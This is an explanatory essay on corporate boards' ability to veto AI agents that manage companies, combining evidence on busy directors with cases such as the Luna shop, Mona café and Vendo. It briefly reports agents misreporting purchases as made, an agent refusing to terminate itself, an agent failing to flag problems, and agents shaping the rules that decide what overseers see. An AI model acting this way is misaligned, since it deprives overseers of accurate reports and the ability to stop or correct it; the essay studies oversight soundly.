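# Directors with many board seats and the human veto over AI agents that manage companies

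## What is a board veto over AI agents, and why would the number of seats a director holds matter?

A board of directors is the group of people who oversee a company on behalf of its shareholders. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the broad strategy and decides on the largest steps, such as buying another company. It leaves daily business to management, which consists of the chief executive and the executives and managers below. The OECD publishes non-binding principles of corporate governance that governments use as a reference. It uses the term for the relations between management, the board, shareholders and other interested parties, and for the structure through which a company sets its objectives and monitors its performance.

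An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human input between steps. If agents come to make most of the decisions that executives make now, the board may be the last group of humans with the power to veto them. But most directors work part-time, and many also sit on other boards. Almost no studies look at such directors overseeing AI agents, so any conclusion about boards and AI management is an inference from evidence on boards that oversee human managers and on people who review automated decisions in other settings.

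### What boards do and how often they meet

Most US boards have eight to 12 members and three or four committees, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. The committees handle work such as audit and executive pay. The chief executive usually has a seat. Most of the others are outside directors, who serve part-time and are not executives of the company. They tend to come from senior jobs elsewhere. *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025) counted 374 new independent directors (roughly, outside directors without close business ties to the company) on the boards of the large US companies in the S&P 500. Of these, 59% had retired and 30% were current or former chief executives.

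Outside directors monitor management by checking its work, and advise it by helping it decide well. A director who picks apart a sales forecast or votes down an acquisition is monitoring, while one who explains to the chief executive how a former employer entered a foreign market is advising. Vetoing an AI agent's decision is a form of monitoring. The same directors do both kinds of work in the same meeting, but extra seats could plausibly improve their advice and weaken their monitoring, because a director who sees four companies from the inside has more to tell each of them but less time to check any one.

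Boards met eight times a year on average, and most met between six and nine times, according to older figures in Davis Polk's *Benchmarking Against the Spencer Stuart S&P 500 Board Practices Report*. Committees also meet, and a board can call an extra meeting in a crisis. But for most of the year, an outside director is away from the company and learns about it mainly from what management sends. In 2024, the investor and board member Steve Singh, in Axios' *AI shakes up corporate boards*, called it "crazy" that boards still got their updates as PDFs every 90 days.

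### What AI agents manage in late 2026

In automated management, AI agents make decisions that executives or managers would otherwise make. AI that only advises falls outside this definition, because humans still decide and the board has no AI decision to veto. In 2024, for example, International Holding Company, one of the most valuable listed companies in the United Arab Emirates, appointed a tool named Aiden Insight to its board as an "AI observer" to analyse company and market data during meetings. The spirits company Dictador gave a humanoid robot, Mika, the title of experimental chief executive, but human executives kept the major decisions, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*.

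AI agents that run operations are newer, and the documented cases are small. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that the shop had made sales but no profit.

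The same startup opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 under another agent, Mona. The agent arranged electricity, internet and an outdoor seating permit competently enough, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs attributed the ordering mistakes to old orders dropping out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Little had improved by November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the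 café took in.

Results look better at Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup. On 9 November 2026 it launched Steve-001, a network of AI agents that runs three small online businesses Skyfall had bought. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one business and was still 3% below its level at purchase at another, while the third was too new to judge. These figures come from Skyfall. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

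So automated management exists at the scale of a shop, a café and a few websites, in businesses whose owners build the agents and have every reason to watch them. In none of these accounts does a board of part-time outside directors hold the veto. Larger companies may follow. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, roughly guessed in June 2026 that AI was two years from being able to replace the people at a company like Walmart, and five years in health care. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports both this guess and a demonstration in which Andon Labs' purchasing agent, Vendo, received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. A board would work from records like these, and a director who read them carefully would have found nothing wrong.

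### Three forms of veto

A board veto is the board's power to refuse, stop or reverse a management decision. A veto over AI agents can take three forms, which require quite different amounts of a director's time.

One form is **approval before an action**, in which the agents prepare a decision and then wait. In the system Skyfall AI has described, a "policy engine" checks each proposed action against an ordered set of rules covering the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. It then assigns one of four levels: run automatically, run and notify, request approval, or block. For example, an owner could let refunds of up to $30 go through and hold larger ones for approval.

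Approval is the strongest form of veto, because nothing happens until a human agrees, but it is also the slowest. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from about April 2026, the AI agent Luna reported dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input, though this is the agent's own account and should be treated with some caution. Even two dozen a day would come to about 1,100 decisions between board meetings at one shop, if the board met eight times a year. A board could approve only a short list of large decisions in advance, as boards already do with human managers. Human executives oversee the decisions that are not on the list, but under automated management perhaps nobody does.

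**Review of flagged exceptions** takes less time because the agents act on their own and humans look only at cases that a rule, or the agent itself, has marked as unusual. When a checkout tool broke in the San Francisco shop, Luna reported it to what the post calls "the Board", whose members it does not name. But reviewers see only the flagged cases, and an agent can fail to flag a problem. Luna had written an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged training, but according to Stan, it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs had to step in and ask it to look up its own rules. Humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The approval step worked, but the matter would not have reached it so soon, or perhaps at all, if the lab had waited for Luna to raise it.

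A further difficulty arises when the agents help to write the filter. Skyfall's policy engine applies both the owner's rules and rules the system has learnt over time. The company says improvements must stay within the owner's limits, which may be enough for an owner who checks. Someone who looks in eight times a year would find it harder to tell whether a quarter with few reported problems meant that the company was well managed or that the filter's rules had drifted.

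The last form is a **reserve power to stop or replace the system**, much as a board can dismiss a chief executive. Directors who rely on it need not read individual decisions. They do have to notice when something has gone wrong overall, agree that it has, and find a person or system to take over, which could be difficult in a company with no human managers left. They also need to be able to stop the agent without its consent, because it may refuse a request. At the demonstration that Lichtenberg described, Vendo refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, though the refusal may have been proper because the journalist had no evident authority over it.

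### Two scenarios in which the veto becomes a formality

Two imagined histories describe how a human veto could remain in law but lose its effect. They are useful because they lay out a sequence of steps that a reader can examine, but they are not evidence that companies will take those steps.

In Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Looking back from 2041*, a narrator describes how companies automated one workflow after another. Human experts at first watch the automated processes closely for errors, but AI turns out to be able to do most of this supervision too. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032. They are mostly gimmicks, with human boards that act rather like managers, and they do not do very well. Within a few years, many companies have a human board, some human employees and effectively nobody in between. Nearly every country still requires directors to be human, but directors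 increasingly leave "much or all of their work" to AI systems, so they keep their veto but no longer do the work they would need to do to know when to use it.

In Cotton-Barratt's story, automated firms cause, on average, significantly less of the harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run firms they replaced, although some still break the law at scale. An empty veto may still be a reason to worry, because this average leaves out rare, large failures. The narrator mentions researchers who fear events that would trigger mass errors, and countries where most companies depend on the same management software. A working veto would matter most in a case like that. Cotton-Barratt adds that the piece explores one way things might go and is not a prediction.

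In the other scenario, from February 2025, US politicians propose in the late 2020s that a person must remain "in the loop" for many corporate and government functions, and the EU passes a milder version in 2028. Critics in the story object that this will lead to rubber-stamping, where people approve proposals without a review that could have led to refusal. Some supporters answer that this is the point, since it keeps people in paid work while AI takes over the tasks. Before long, office workers fill a few hours with meetings and with approvals that a contract or statute requires. Companies complain to governments about the rules and admit off the record that the humans are not really in the loop. Firms that pay for human involvement also have to compete with firms that have dropped it.

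This scenario is mostly about employees, and applying it to directors takes a further, fairly small step. An outside director also holds a post that exists partly because the law requires it, and collects the fee for the seat (an average of $336,352 a year at S&P 500 companies in 2025, mostly in shares) whether or not the board ever refuses anything. If AI systems also do the reading, each seat takes fewer hours, and the obvious use for the hours saved is another seat. Cotton-Barratt does not draw that conclusion, which rests on how companies pay directors and may not follow even from that.

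### The question in precise form

Studies usually call a director busy if they hold three or more board seats. Someone with four seats, on boards that each meet eight times a year, has 32 board meetings a year to prepare for, in addition to any committee work. Anderson and colleagues found that 81% of S&P 500 boards set a numerical limit on their directors' public company seats, most often three or four besides their own. These limits suggest that boards think holding too many seats is a problem, but they provide little evidence that it is. Holding several seats might even help, since a director who has seen the same management software at three companies could recognise a fault in it at a fourth.

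For a veto to stop a bad decision, four things have to happen. The decision has to reach the directors, they have to examine it well enough to see that it is bad, they have to be willing to refuse it, and the refusal has to take effect in time. In symbols, the chance that the veto works is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{reaches}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{reaches}) \times P(\text{refused} \mid \text{recognised}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{refused})$$

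where each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With made-up numbers, if every step succeeds nine times in ten, the veto stops about two thirds of bad decisions. If divided attention cuts the second factor to one half, the figure falls to a little over a third, and the board's legal power is exactly what it was before.

Lack of knowledge, as well as lack of time, could lower the second factor. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), about 600 directors of US public companies named AI as their leading capability challenge, yet only 27% rated specialised expertise, in AI or anything else, as very important in choosing the next board member. A director who holds one seat but doesn't understand the system may do no better than a busy director who does. Any test of whether a veto that exists on paper still stops bad decisions when directors divide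 their time among several companies must therefore separate the effect of seats from the effect of knowledge. It must also separate what directors do under human managers from what they would do under AI agents.

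## Why do directors take many seats, and how do they divide their time?

A director decides how many seats to accept and how many hours to give each company. US companies must disclose their directors' seats and pay, so the data on both are good, but the data on hours are much weaker.

### Seats, pay and hours

At S&P 500 companies, independent directors sit on about two public company boards on average, the same as a decade ago. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive search firm that recruits directors, found that 39% held one seat, 35% two, 21% three and 6% four. Just over a quarter were busy by the usual definition of three or more seats. The number of directors with five seats fell from 89 a decade ago to 20 in 2024 and zero in 2025. These counts leave out private companies, charities and full-time jobs, so some directors have less time than their seats suggest.

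Most director pay is fixed. According to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 500 Director Compensation* (2025), 99% of boards pay an annual retainer, which averages $146,605, and most add stock. Only 2% still pay a fee for each board meeting, down from 62% in 2005. Pearl Meyer's *Boards Strike Meeting Fees Amid Rising Workloads* found that 10% did so in a wider group of 1,400 companies. Directors can earn more by taking on a role such as chairing the audit committee, which adds an average of $31,404, but the company pays the same whether the role takes 100 hours or 300. Even a board that meets more than twice as often as the median doesn't necessarily pay materially more, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Director Compensation Is Up, But Not For Leadership Roles*. The National Association of Corporate Directors' *Public Company Director Pay Rises 3% as Board Expectations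 Expand* (2026) reported that median pay rose only slightly in 2025 although boards' responsibilities kept growing.

Estimates of hours come from surveys and rules of thumb. In Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment*, an undated survey by another search firm, most respondents said one seat takes 20 to 40 days a year, give or take 20 days, including preparation and informal conversations. That is 160 to 320 hours at eight hours a day. In *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, Yermack (2002) assumed about 250 hours a year for a conscientious director, near the middle of that range. Masulis and Mobbs (2013), in *Independent director incentives*, quote a 2007 American Bar Association guide that gives the same figure. At 250 hours, the average S&P 500 director's total pay of $336,352 comes to about $1,345 an hour.

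Formal meetings take up only part of that time. S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in the 2025 count, down from 7.7 a year earlier, and audit committees met 8.1 times. A director who sits on a company's board and its audit committee therefore has about 15 meetings a year, and a director who does so at three companies has about 45.

*The Labor Market for Directors, Reputational Concerns, and Externalities* (Levit and Malenko, 2012) lists several reasons besides money to take a board seat, including prestige, publicity, power and access to useful networks. A seat can also lead to other seats, because boards like to appoint people who have served before. In Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), first-time directors made up 24% of new appointments, down from 31% in 2025. The Conference Board's *Fewer Fresh Faces are Entering Corporate Boardrooms* (2026) reported a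 similar shift in November. These figures suggest that offers often go to people who have had offers before, though those people may not hold several seats at once.

### A small model of seats and attention

Suppose a director holds $n$ equal seats and spends $h$ hours a year on each. The director's gain for the year is

$$U = n\,[F + R(h) - q(h)L] - C(nh)$$

Here $F$ is the fee for one seat, and $R(h)$ is the reputation gain from attention, in dollars. The chance of losing a seat that year is $q(h)$, and losing it would cost the director $L$. The cost of effort, $C$, depends on the total hours worked. More attention improves the director's reputation and lowers the chance of losing a seat, but it doesn't change the fee.

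To work an example, take a fee of $336,000 and use 250 hours as the normal workload for a director with one seat. The other numbers are made up:

$$R(h) = 30{,}000 \ln\frac{h}{250}, \qquad q(h) = 0.05 - 0.02 \ln\frac{h}{250}, \qquad C(H) = 0.4H^2$$

Each time, halving the hours spent on a company costs the director about $21,000 in reputation and adds 1.4 percentage points to a 5% chance of losing the seat. Losing the seat costs $1 million, or about three years' fees. Each extra hour of work is more tiresome than the one before.

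The director adds hours at a company until another hour would gain no more than it costs. Another hour gains $50{,}000/h$ dollars, of which 30,000 comes from reputation and 20,000 from a safer seat, and it costs $0.8nh$. Setting the two equal gives

$$h = \frac{250}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| | One seat | Three seats | Five seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per company | 250 | 144 | 112 |
| Total hours | 250 | 433 | 559 |
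| Fees | $336,000 | $1,008,000 | $1,680,000 |
| Reputation lost | $0 | $49,000 | $121,000 |
| Expected cost of losing seats | $50,000 | $183,000 | $330,000 |
| Cost of effort | $25,000 | $75,000 | $125,000 |
| Director's net gain | $261,000 | $701,000 | $1,104,000 |

A director with five seats works more than twice as much as a director with one and is more than four times as well off, but each company gets less than half the attention. A director who goes from three seats to four gains about $205,000 after all costs. Each of the three existing companies gets 19 fewer hours of the director's time but still pays the full fee.

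The fee does not appear in the formula for $h$, so doubling it would make every seat more attractive without increasing the hours a director spends on each. Reputation and the risk of losing a seat affect the hours, but in this example they are too weak to stop a director from wanting more seats. They would have to matter about three and a half times as much (with the cost of effort scaled up to match) before a director with three seats turned down a fourth.

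The model leaves out some things that could help the companies. Experience from other boards could make a busy director's 144 hours worth more than a novice's 250. Many directors presumably also work carefully because they think they should. Finally, a director can't take a fifth seat without an offer, and the best-known opposing argument starts from that fact.

### Does reputation keep directors attentive?

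In 1983, Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that outside directors have good reason to monitor well because they want to be known as experts in "decision control", the work of approving and checking other people's decisions. Companies look for such experts when they fill seats, so a director known for careful monitoring gets more offers, and one whose company suffers a breakdown of control loses value in the market for directors. On this view, a director with four seats has probably earned them and has more to lose from a scandal, which means that $R$ is steep in the model.

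Fama and Jensen thought the signal would be credible when companies paid directors little and a failure hurt them badly. Today's pay may make that condition harder to meet. Myles Mace had taken a darker view in 1971. According to Masulis and Mobbs, he thought directors mostly wanted pay, prestige and experience, so they concentrated on keeping their seats instead of watching the chief executive closely.

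Masulis and Mobbs tested whether reputation affects how directors divide their effort, using data on 17,525 independent directors at S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2006. For each director with several seats, they ranked the companies by market value, assuming that a larger company brings more prestige. US companies must disclose when a director misses more than a quarter of the year's meetings. This happened in 2.13% of cases at directors' most prestigious boards and 3.08% at their least prestigious ones. One director attended at least 75% of meetings every year at the largest of several companies but attended fewer than that in two years at a smaller one.

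Because meetings at large companies might simply be harder to skip, Masulis and Mobbs looked at 319 cases in which a company moved up a director's ranking because another of the director's companies had shrunk. The director became less likely to miss meetings at the company that moved up, compared with colleagues on the same board. The effect was stronger in the 81 cases where that company had not grown at all.

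Directors were also quicker to leave their less prestigious boards when the company's stock did poorly. When a company's stock returns fell from the top quarter of the sample to the bottom quarter, the chance that a director would be gone the next year rose from 10.5% to 13.1% at low-ranked boards but did not change significantly at high-ranked ones. The same fall in returns raised the chance that the chief executive would be forced out by 126% where an average share of directors ranked the board highly, but by 97% where none did.

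These results support part of Fama and Jensen's argument, since directors do work harder where their reputation is at stake. But they also mean that the same incentive can take attention away from a director's other companies. Once Masulis and Mobbs accounted for prestige, the number of other seats had no significant link with absences, so a company may need to worry less about how many seats its director holds than about how prestigious it is compared with the director's other companies. But attendance is a crude measure, because almost all directors attend at least 75% of meetings, and a director can attend every meeting without having read the board papers.

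Wang and Verwijmeren found that directors also shift attention among their boards over time and monitor a company less when they are distracted. Masulis (2026), in *How Valuable Are Independent Directors?*, estimated that about one in five independent directors is seriously distracted each year. Those directors miss more meetings and are more likely to resign. A count of seats would not show this distraction, because a director with two seats may have almost no time for one company during a crisis at the other.

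Directors also appear to face only light penalties for poor monitoring. In 2006 and 2007, it emerged that many US companies had backdated executives' stock options, choosing a past grant date when the share price was low. *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay* found that shareholders withheld votes from members of the pay committees at these companies, and that more of those members left. But directors of the companies involved suffered no similar penalties at their other boards. If a failure at one company puts only that seat at risk, a director with five seats can expect to keep the other four.

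### Do meeting fees and shares make up the difference?

Small payments can change what directors do, at least when they depend on something easy to observe. Adams and Ferreira (2008), in *Do directors perform for pay?*, studied directors' meeting attendance at listed companies from 1996 to 2003, when meeting fees were common and averaged roughly $1,000. Directors were less likely to have attendance problems where the fees were higher. Adams and Ferreira found this surprising, because $1,000 is a small part of a typical director's wealth. An earlier version of the paper (2005) found the same pattern in two separate data sets, and Masulis and Mobbs found it in theirs.

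It isn't clear why such a small fee would affect attendance. It may remind directors that the company expects them to attend, or boards that care about attendance may be more likely to pay one. In either case, directors could collect the fee by attending without reading the board papers. Most large companies have since dropped attendance fees, removing even this link between pay and effort.

Shares link a director's wealth to the company's results. Yermack followed 734 outside directors whom Fortune 500 companies appointed between 1994 and 1996, and measured what they gained over five years when the company did well. The gains came mostly from shares and options. Directors in the middle half of the sample received between $186,000 and $428,000 over the five years, and about 8% received more than $1 million. Good performance also brought a few new seats. When a company beat the market by one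 standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies) for two years, its directors gained about 0.2 extra seats each. Poor performance made directors more likely to leave, but the effect was less than a third as large as it was for chief executives.

Yermack's published version, *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors* (2004), estimates that a director gains about 11 cents from pay, retention and new seats combined for every $1,000 rise in the company's value. Across a typical swing in performance, that came to about $285,000, which is a lot for part-time work but gives a director little financial reason to examine any one decision. If the link also holds for losses, a director who fails to stop a mistake that costs shareholders $100 million loses about $11,000, less than 4% of one year's pay for another seat.

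### When the market rewards friendliness to management

Fama and Jensen assumed that companies want directors who monitor well. In the model in *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (Levit and Malenko, 2013), whether a company wants such directors depends on who controls it. Shareholders in control look for directors who will stand up to management, while managers in control invite people who won't cause trouble. A director who hopes for more seats therefore has to guess which kind of company will make the offers.

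Directors' behavior then affects who controls the company. Directors who want a tough reputation strengthen shareholders at their own companies, which then look for tough directors. Directors who want to seem friendly leave managers in charge, and those managers look for more friendly directors. So even if companies are otherwise alike, there can be two stable outcomes, one with mostly strong boards and one with mostly weak boards.

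In a simplified version, suppose shareholders fill a share $s$ of open seats, managers fill the rest, and all seats are equally valuable. A tough reputation then brings more offers than a friendly one if $s$ is above one half, and fewer if it is below. Near one half, a small change in who fills the seats could switch which reputation the whole market rewards. The same desire for more seats therefore improves monitoring when $s$ is above one half and damages it when $s$ is below.

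Lel and Miller (2015) compared countries and found that a shareholder-friendly reputation helps directors win more seats where governance is strong, which fits half of the theory. It is harder to say where the US market stands now. In PwC's 2026 survey, 81% of directors rated a candidate's fit with the board's culture and ways of working as very important. Directors on a board that values hard questions could give that rating, but so would directors on a board that dislikes argument.

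### What this predicts for a small company run largely by AI agents

None of these researchers studied automated management, so the predictions here are inferences from human-run companies, most of them large.

An outside director might sit on the boards of two large companies and a much smaller listed company where AI agents handle purchasing, prices and hiring. Masulis and Mobbs's results suggest that the director will give the small company the least attention. In the model, if attention to the small company brings the director only two fifths as much in reputation and job security as attention to a large one, the director gives about 161 hours a year to each large company and 65 to the small one. If the small company's agents make two dozen decisions a day, the director has 27 seconds for each, assuming no time is spent in meetings. A director with only one seat and 250 hours would have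 about 100 seconds. Neither director could review every decision, so the extra seats matter mainly because they leave less time to pick out the ones that deserve a closer look.

The same director may also be the first to leave if the company gets into trouble. That would matter more if AI agents managed the company, because there might be no human managers left to step in.

Small companies may still get attentive directors. Their directors often hold no other seat, and Masulis and Mobbs found that directors with only one seat miss fewer meetings. They also point out that a seat at a small, young company might help a director's reputation if the company is highly visible. A company known for being run by AI could be that visible, at least until such companies become common.

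Fama and Jensen's argument is strongest for failures that outsiders can see. A director would have good reason to worry about an agent that broke the law and made the news, but few outsiders would ever learn which director had missed slow waste, such as the Stockholm café's 3,000 rubber gloves.

Adams and Ferreira's evidence suggests that even a modest meeting fee would probably improve directors' attendance at a company managed by AI agents. But the fee would not increase their oversight in the weeks between meetings, when the agents keep making decisions.

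A $10 million mistake would cost a director about $1,100 by Yermack's figure, but that figure comes from Fortune 500 companies. Directors of small companies may own a larger share of the business. In Masulis and Mobbs's sample, the average independent director owned 0.22% of the company and would lose $22,000 from the same mistake. A few directors with large holdings probably raise that average, so most would lose less.

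In Levit and Malenko's model, the outcome would depend on who chooses the directors. AI agents have no obvious career reason to prefer friendly directors. A founder who wants the agents left alone might prefer them, and so might the software's supplier if it had a say in appointments. Outside investors worried about the agents would want directors who are willing to refuse. Whichever group fills most of the seats at the early companies could influence how directors behave at later ones, because directors would learn what kind of reputation gets them the next seat.

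## Do directors with many seats oversee human managers less well?

The evidence suggests that holding many seats does modest harm on average, more to directors' monitoring than to their advice. Busy directors have fewer hours for each company, but their oversight is not necessarily worse, since they may be more able or more experienced than colleagues with one seat. Researchers have debated the question for more than 20 years, using data on companies with human managers, most of them in the US. The University at Buffalo (2020) reported that the share of directors with two or more seats rose from 26.8% to 40% between 1996 and 2016.

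### Two studies that disagree

*Too Busy to Mind the Business?* (Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard, 2003) studied 3,190 US companies with at least $100 million in assets in 1995. About 84% of the directors held only one seat among these companies, about 6% held three or more, and two people held 11 each. Directors with many seats did not appear to neglect their work. They served on more committees than other directors and attended more committee meetings. Companies whose directors held more seats did not perform worse afterwards and were no more likely to be sued for securities fraud.

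Evidence from South Africa is similar. Mans-Kemp, Viviers and Weir's *Investigating the extent and impact of director overboardedness using a comprehensive measure* found that overboarded directors attended about the same share of board meetings as other directors, and that directors with three or more positions attended more committee meetings.

Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, reached the opposite conclusion from data on 508 of the largest US industrial companies between 1989 and 1995. They measured a company's value as its liabilities plus the market value of its shares, divided by the accounting value of its assets, a ratio later studies usually call Tobin's Q. The ratio was about 0.04 lower at companies with busy boards, roughly the difference earlier research had found when a board grows from eight members to nine. Return on assets, which is yearly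 profit relative to what the company owns, was 0.24 percentage points lower, a difference Fich and Shivdasani did not consider particularly large.

Their result on dismissals matters more for a veto, because dismissing a chief executive is the closest thing in these data to stopping an AI system that manages a company. Across 2,844 company-years, boards forced out 58 chief executives, or about 2% a year. When return on assets fell by 50% relative to the industry, the chance of a forced exit rose by 3.5 percentage points under boards that were not busy but by only 0.6 points under busy boards. Where outside directors made up at least half of the board, the increases were 6.9 and 1.5 points. But if forced exits were equally common under both kinds of board, only about a dozen of the 58 took place under busy boards, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

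The two studies disagree partly because they measure busyness differently. Ferris and colleagues mostly averaged the number of seats per director, while Fich and Shivdasani counted a director as busy if he or she held three or more seats, and asked whether at least half of the outside directors were busy. In 1993, Gannett's five outside directors held 3.4 seats on average, but one held nine and only two were busy. At Clorox, the average was 2.7, yet three of the six outside directors were busy. When Fich and Shivdasani used averages on their own data, the link between busyness and company value was no longer significant.

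Their count is probably better suited to a veto. A board rejects a proposal by majority vote, so it can cope with one director who has nine seats more easily than with a majority who have three or four each.

Share prices suggest that investors also care whether busy directors are a majority on the board. Ferris and colleagues found that a company's shares rose by 2.1% on average when it announced its first busy director. From the same data, Fich and Shivdasani calculated that shares fell by 1.2% when a company that already had a busy director appointed another. In 23 cases in their own sample, a director joined another company's board, which gave a board the director already sat on a majority of busy directors. Shares in the company with that newly busy board fell by 1.8% on average.

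The most striking case is Elaine Chao, who sat on six boards when news broke in December 2000 that she would join the US cabinet. Shares in all six companies rose, by 3.8% on average after adjusting for the market. But Fich and Shivdasani point out that investors may have hoped to benefit from having a friend in government.

### How talent hides the cost of extra seats

Ferris and colleagues found that directors whose companies had done well went on to hold more seats, as Fama and Jensen's reputation argument predicts. If talented directors tend to hold more seats, their companies may do well despite their divided attention, and simply comparing companies by how many seats their directors hold will understate the harm from holding many.

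Suppose a director's contribution to a company is $\alpha T - \beta n$, where $T$ is talent, $n$ is the number of seats and $\beta$ is the cost of the attention lost to each seat. A comparison between directors then finds

$$\text{measured effect of one more seat} = \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,n)}{\mathrm{Var}(n)} - \beta$$

The first term is the extra talent that tends to come with an extra seat. For example, if lost attention cost the company $1 million a year and the extra talent were worth $1.2 million, each additional seat would seem to add $200,000. But when a particular director takes one more seat, that director's talent stays the same, so the company would lose the full $1 million. $\beta$ determines whether a board's veto weakens as its members take more seats. A company choosing between a busy candidate and an untested one needs to know both terms.

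Selection can also exaggerate the harm that busy directors do. A chief executive who dislikes scrutiny may prefer directors with no time for it, and Ferris and colleagues cite earlier research by Shivdasani and Yermack that found directors with several seats were more likely to get another when the chief executive helped to choose. A company like that might perform badly whether or not its directors were busy. Directors also select themselves. In a 1998 survey, 56% of outside directors at Fortune 500 companies had turned down a seat, mostly for lack of time, so the people who accept many seats may be unusually free or efficient.

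In *Going Overboard?*, Cashman, Gillan and Jun (2012) tried to reconcile the two studies using 11,494 company-years of data from 1999 to 2008. They first compared different companies, as Ferris and colleagues had done. Then they added firm fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between companies, such as a famous brand, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time. The table shows the difference in Tobin's Q associated with having a busy board.

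| | Between companies | Within each company over time |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +0.160 | −0.019 (not significant) |
| S&P 500 | −0.130 | −0.085 |
| Smaller companies | +0.174 | −0.102 |

Without fixed effects, the result depends on which companies are in the sample. Large companies do worse with busy boards, as Fich and Shivdasani found, while smaller ones do better. Ferris and colleagues, who found no harm, had used an earlier sample made up mostly of smaller companies. With fixed effects, when a board becomes busy, Tobin's Q tends to be 3.8% lower at S&P 500 companies and 5.3% lower at smaller ones, although both estimates are significant only at the lenient 10% level. Cashman and colleagues also found some sign that the link weakened after 2002, when the Sarbanes–Oxley Act tightened the rules on financial reporting.

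Fixed effects do not fully solve the problem. A company's board usually becomes busier because new people join it, and the newcomers differ from their predecessors in talent as well as in the number of seats they hold. Separating the effects of talent and workload requires an event that changes the workload of a director who stays on the board.

### When a director suddenly gains or loses time

When a director dies, colleagues on the same committee have to take over the work. Some of them also sit on the boards of other companies, which did nothing to cause the extra load. In *Distracted Directors*, Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014) studied 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which affected 2,551 companies through shared directors. After a sudden death, shares fell by 1.55% on average at companies whose director had served on a committee with the person who died.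 Shares barely moved at companies whose director had sat on the same board as that person but not the same committee. Grief or gossip is unlikely to explain the difference, because all these directors had lost a colleague but only those on the same committee had gained much work.

Share prices fell more when the shared committee was the audit committee, which probably takes the most time, and when the directors were already busy. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which could be wrong. But Falato and colleagues also found that the quality of reported earnings declined at the affected companies and chief executives took more for themselves. They repeated the test with 189 deaths of chief executives, which also create work for a board, and found a similar fall in share prices.

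When one company buys another, the target's board usually dissolves and its members lose a seat, which leaves them more time for their remaining companies. Hauser (2018), in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, found that losing a seat this way was associated with a rise of about 0.3% in return on assets at each remaining company, or nearly $6 million in operating income at the median company in the S&P 1500. The directors also became about 4% more likely to join a committee and 3% more likely to chair one.

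Hauser considered whether the merger might have taught the directors something or frightened them into working harder. The gains were larger when the lost seat was far away, which fits a saving in travel and time better than either of those explanations. Merger bids that later fell through produced no similar gain. *Busy directors and firm performance* (Daniliuc, Li and Wee, 2021) repeated the study with more data and confirmed its findings.

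If a company loses about as much when one of its directors joins another board as it gains when one leaves another board, a director who takes a fourth seat for the average S&P 500 fee could cost each of the other three companies several million dollars a year. The director would bear almost none of that loss, because directors' wealth depends only weakly on company value. This comparison is rough because most companies in Hauser's sample were smaller than those in the S&P 500, and it leaves out anything the fourth company gains.

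Deaths and mergers are rare, and they change a director's contacts or colleagues as well as the workload. Masulis and Emma Zhang therefore studied a wider range of distractions among directors of S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2013. Some were personal, such as a serious illness or a major award. Others were events, such as a takeover or a misconduct investigation, at another company where the director had an important role.

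Distraction made a director 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of the year's meetings. When the share of distracted directors on a board rose by one standard deviation, median return on assets fell by 2.9%. The results held when Masulis and Zhang used only personal distractions and those unrelated to poor performance, so they are unlikely to have just found bad directors who were failing at two companies at once. The sample also included directors with one seat, who can also be distracted, so part of the problem would remain if nobody held a second seat.

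In *Director attention and firm value*, Wang and Verwijmeren (2018) looked for distractions that no single director could have caused. If a director of a food company also sits on the board of a carmaker, a turbulent quarter for the car industry will probably draw attention away from the food company. They identified such quarters by unusually volatile share prices and gave more weight to seats at relatively large companies. In data from 1996 to 2017, an average level of distraction went with a 3.3% lower Tobin's Q and with share returns about 0.7 percentage points lower per quarter. Good news in the other industry lowered the company's value just as bad news did, which fits a simple attention explanation.

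Some of these losses seem to come from managers doing too little, rather than from bad decisions that an attentive board would have refused. Wang and Verwijmeren found that managers with distracted boards invested less and announced fewer takeovers, and that the takeovers they did announce were no worse than usual. Managers seemed to use their freedom to take things easy. A veto can't make a manager act, so some of the measured losses have little to do with vetoes. Masulis and Zhang, however, found that takeovers became less profitable, mainly when the distracted directors had experience of takeovers. This is closer to a failure to stop bad decisions, though the deals may instead have suffered because those directors gave less advice.

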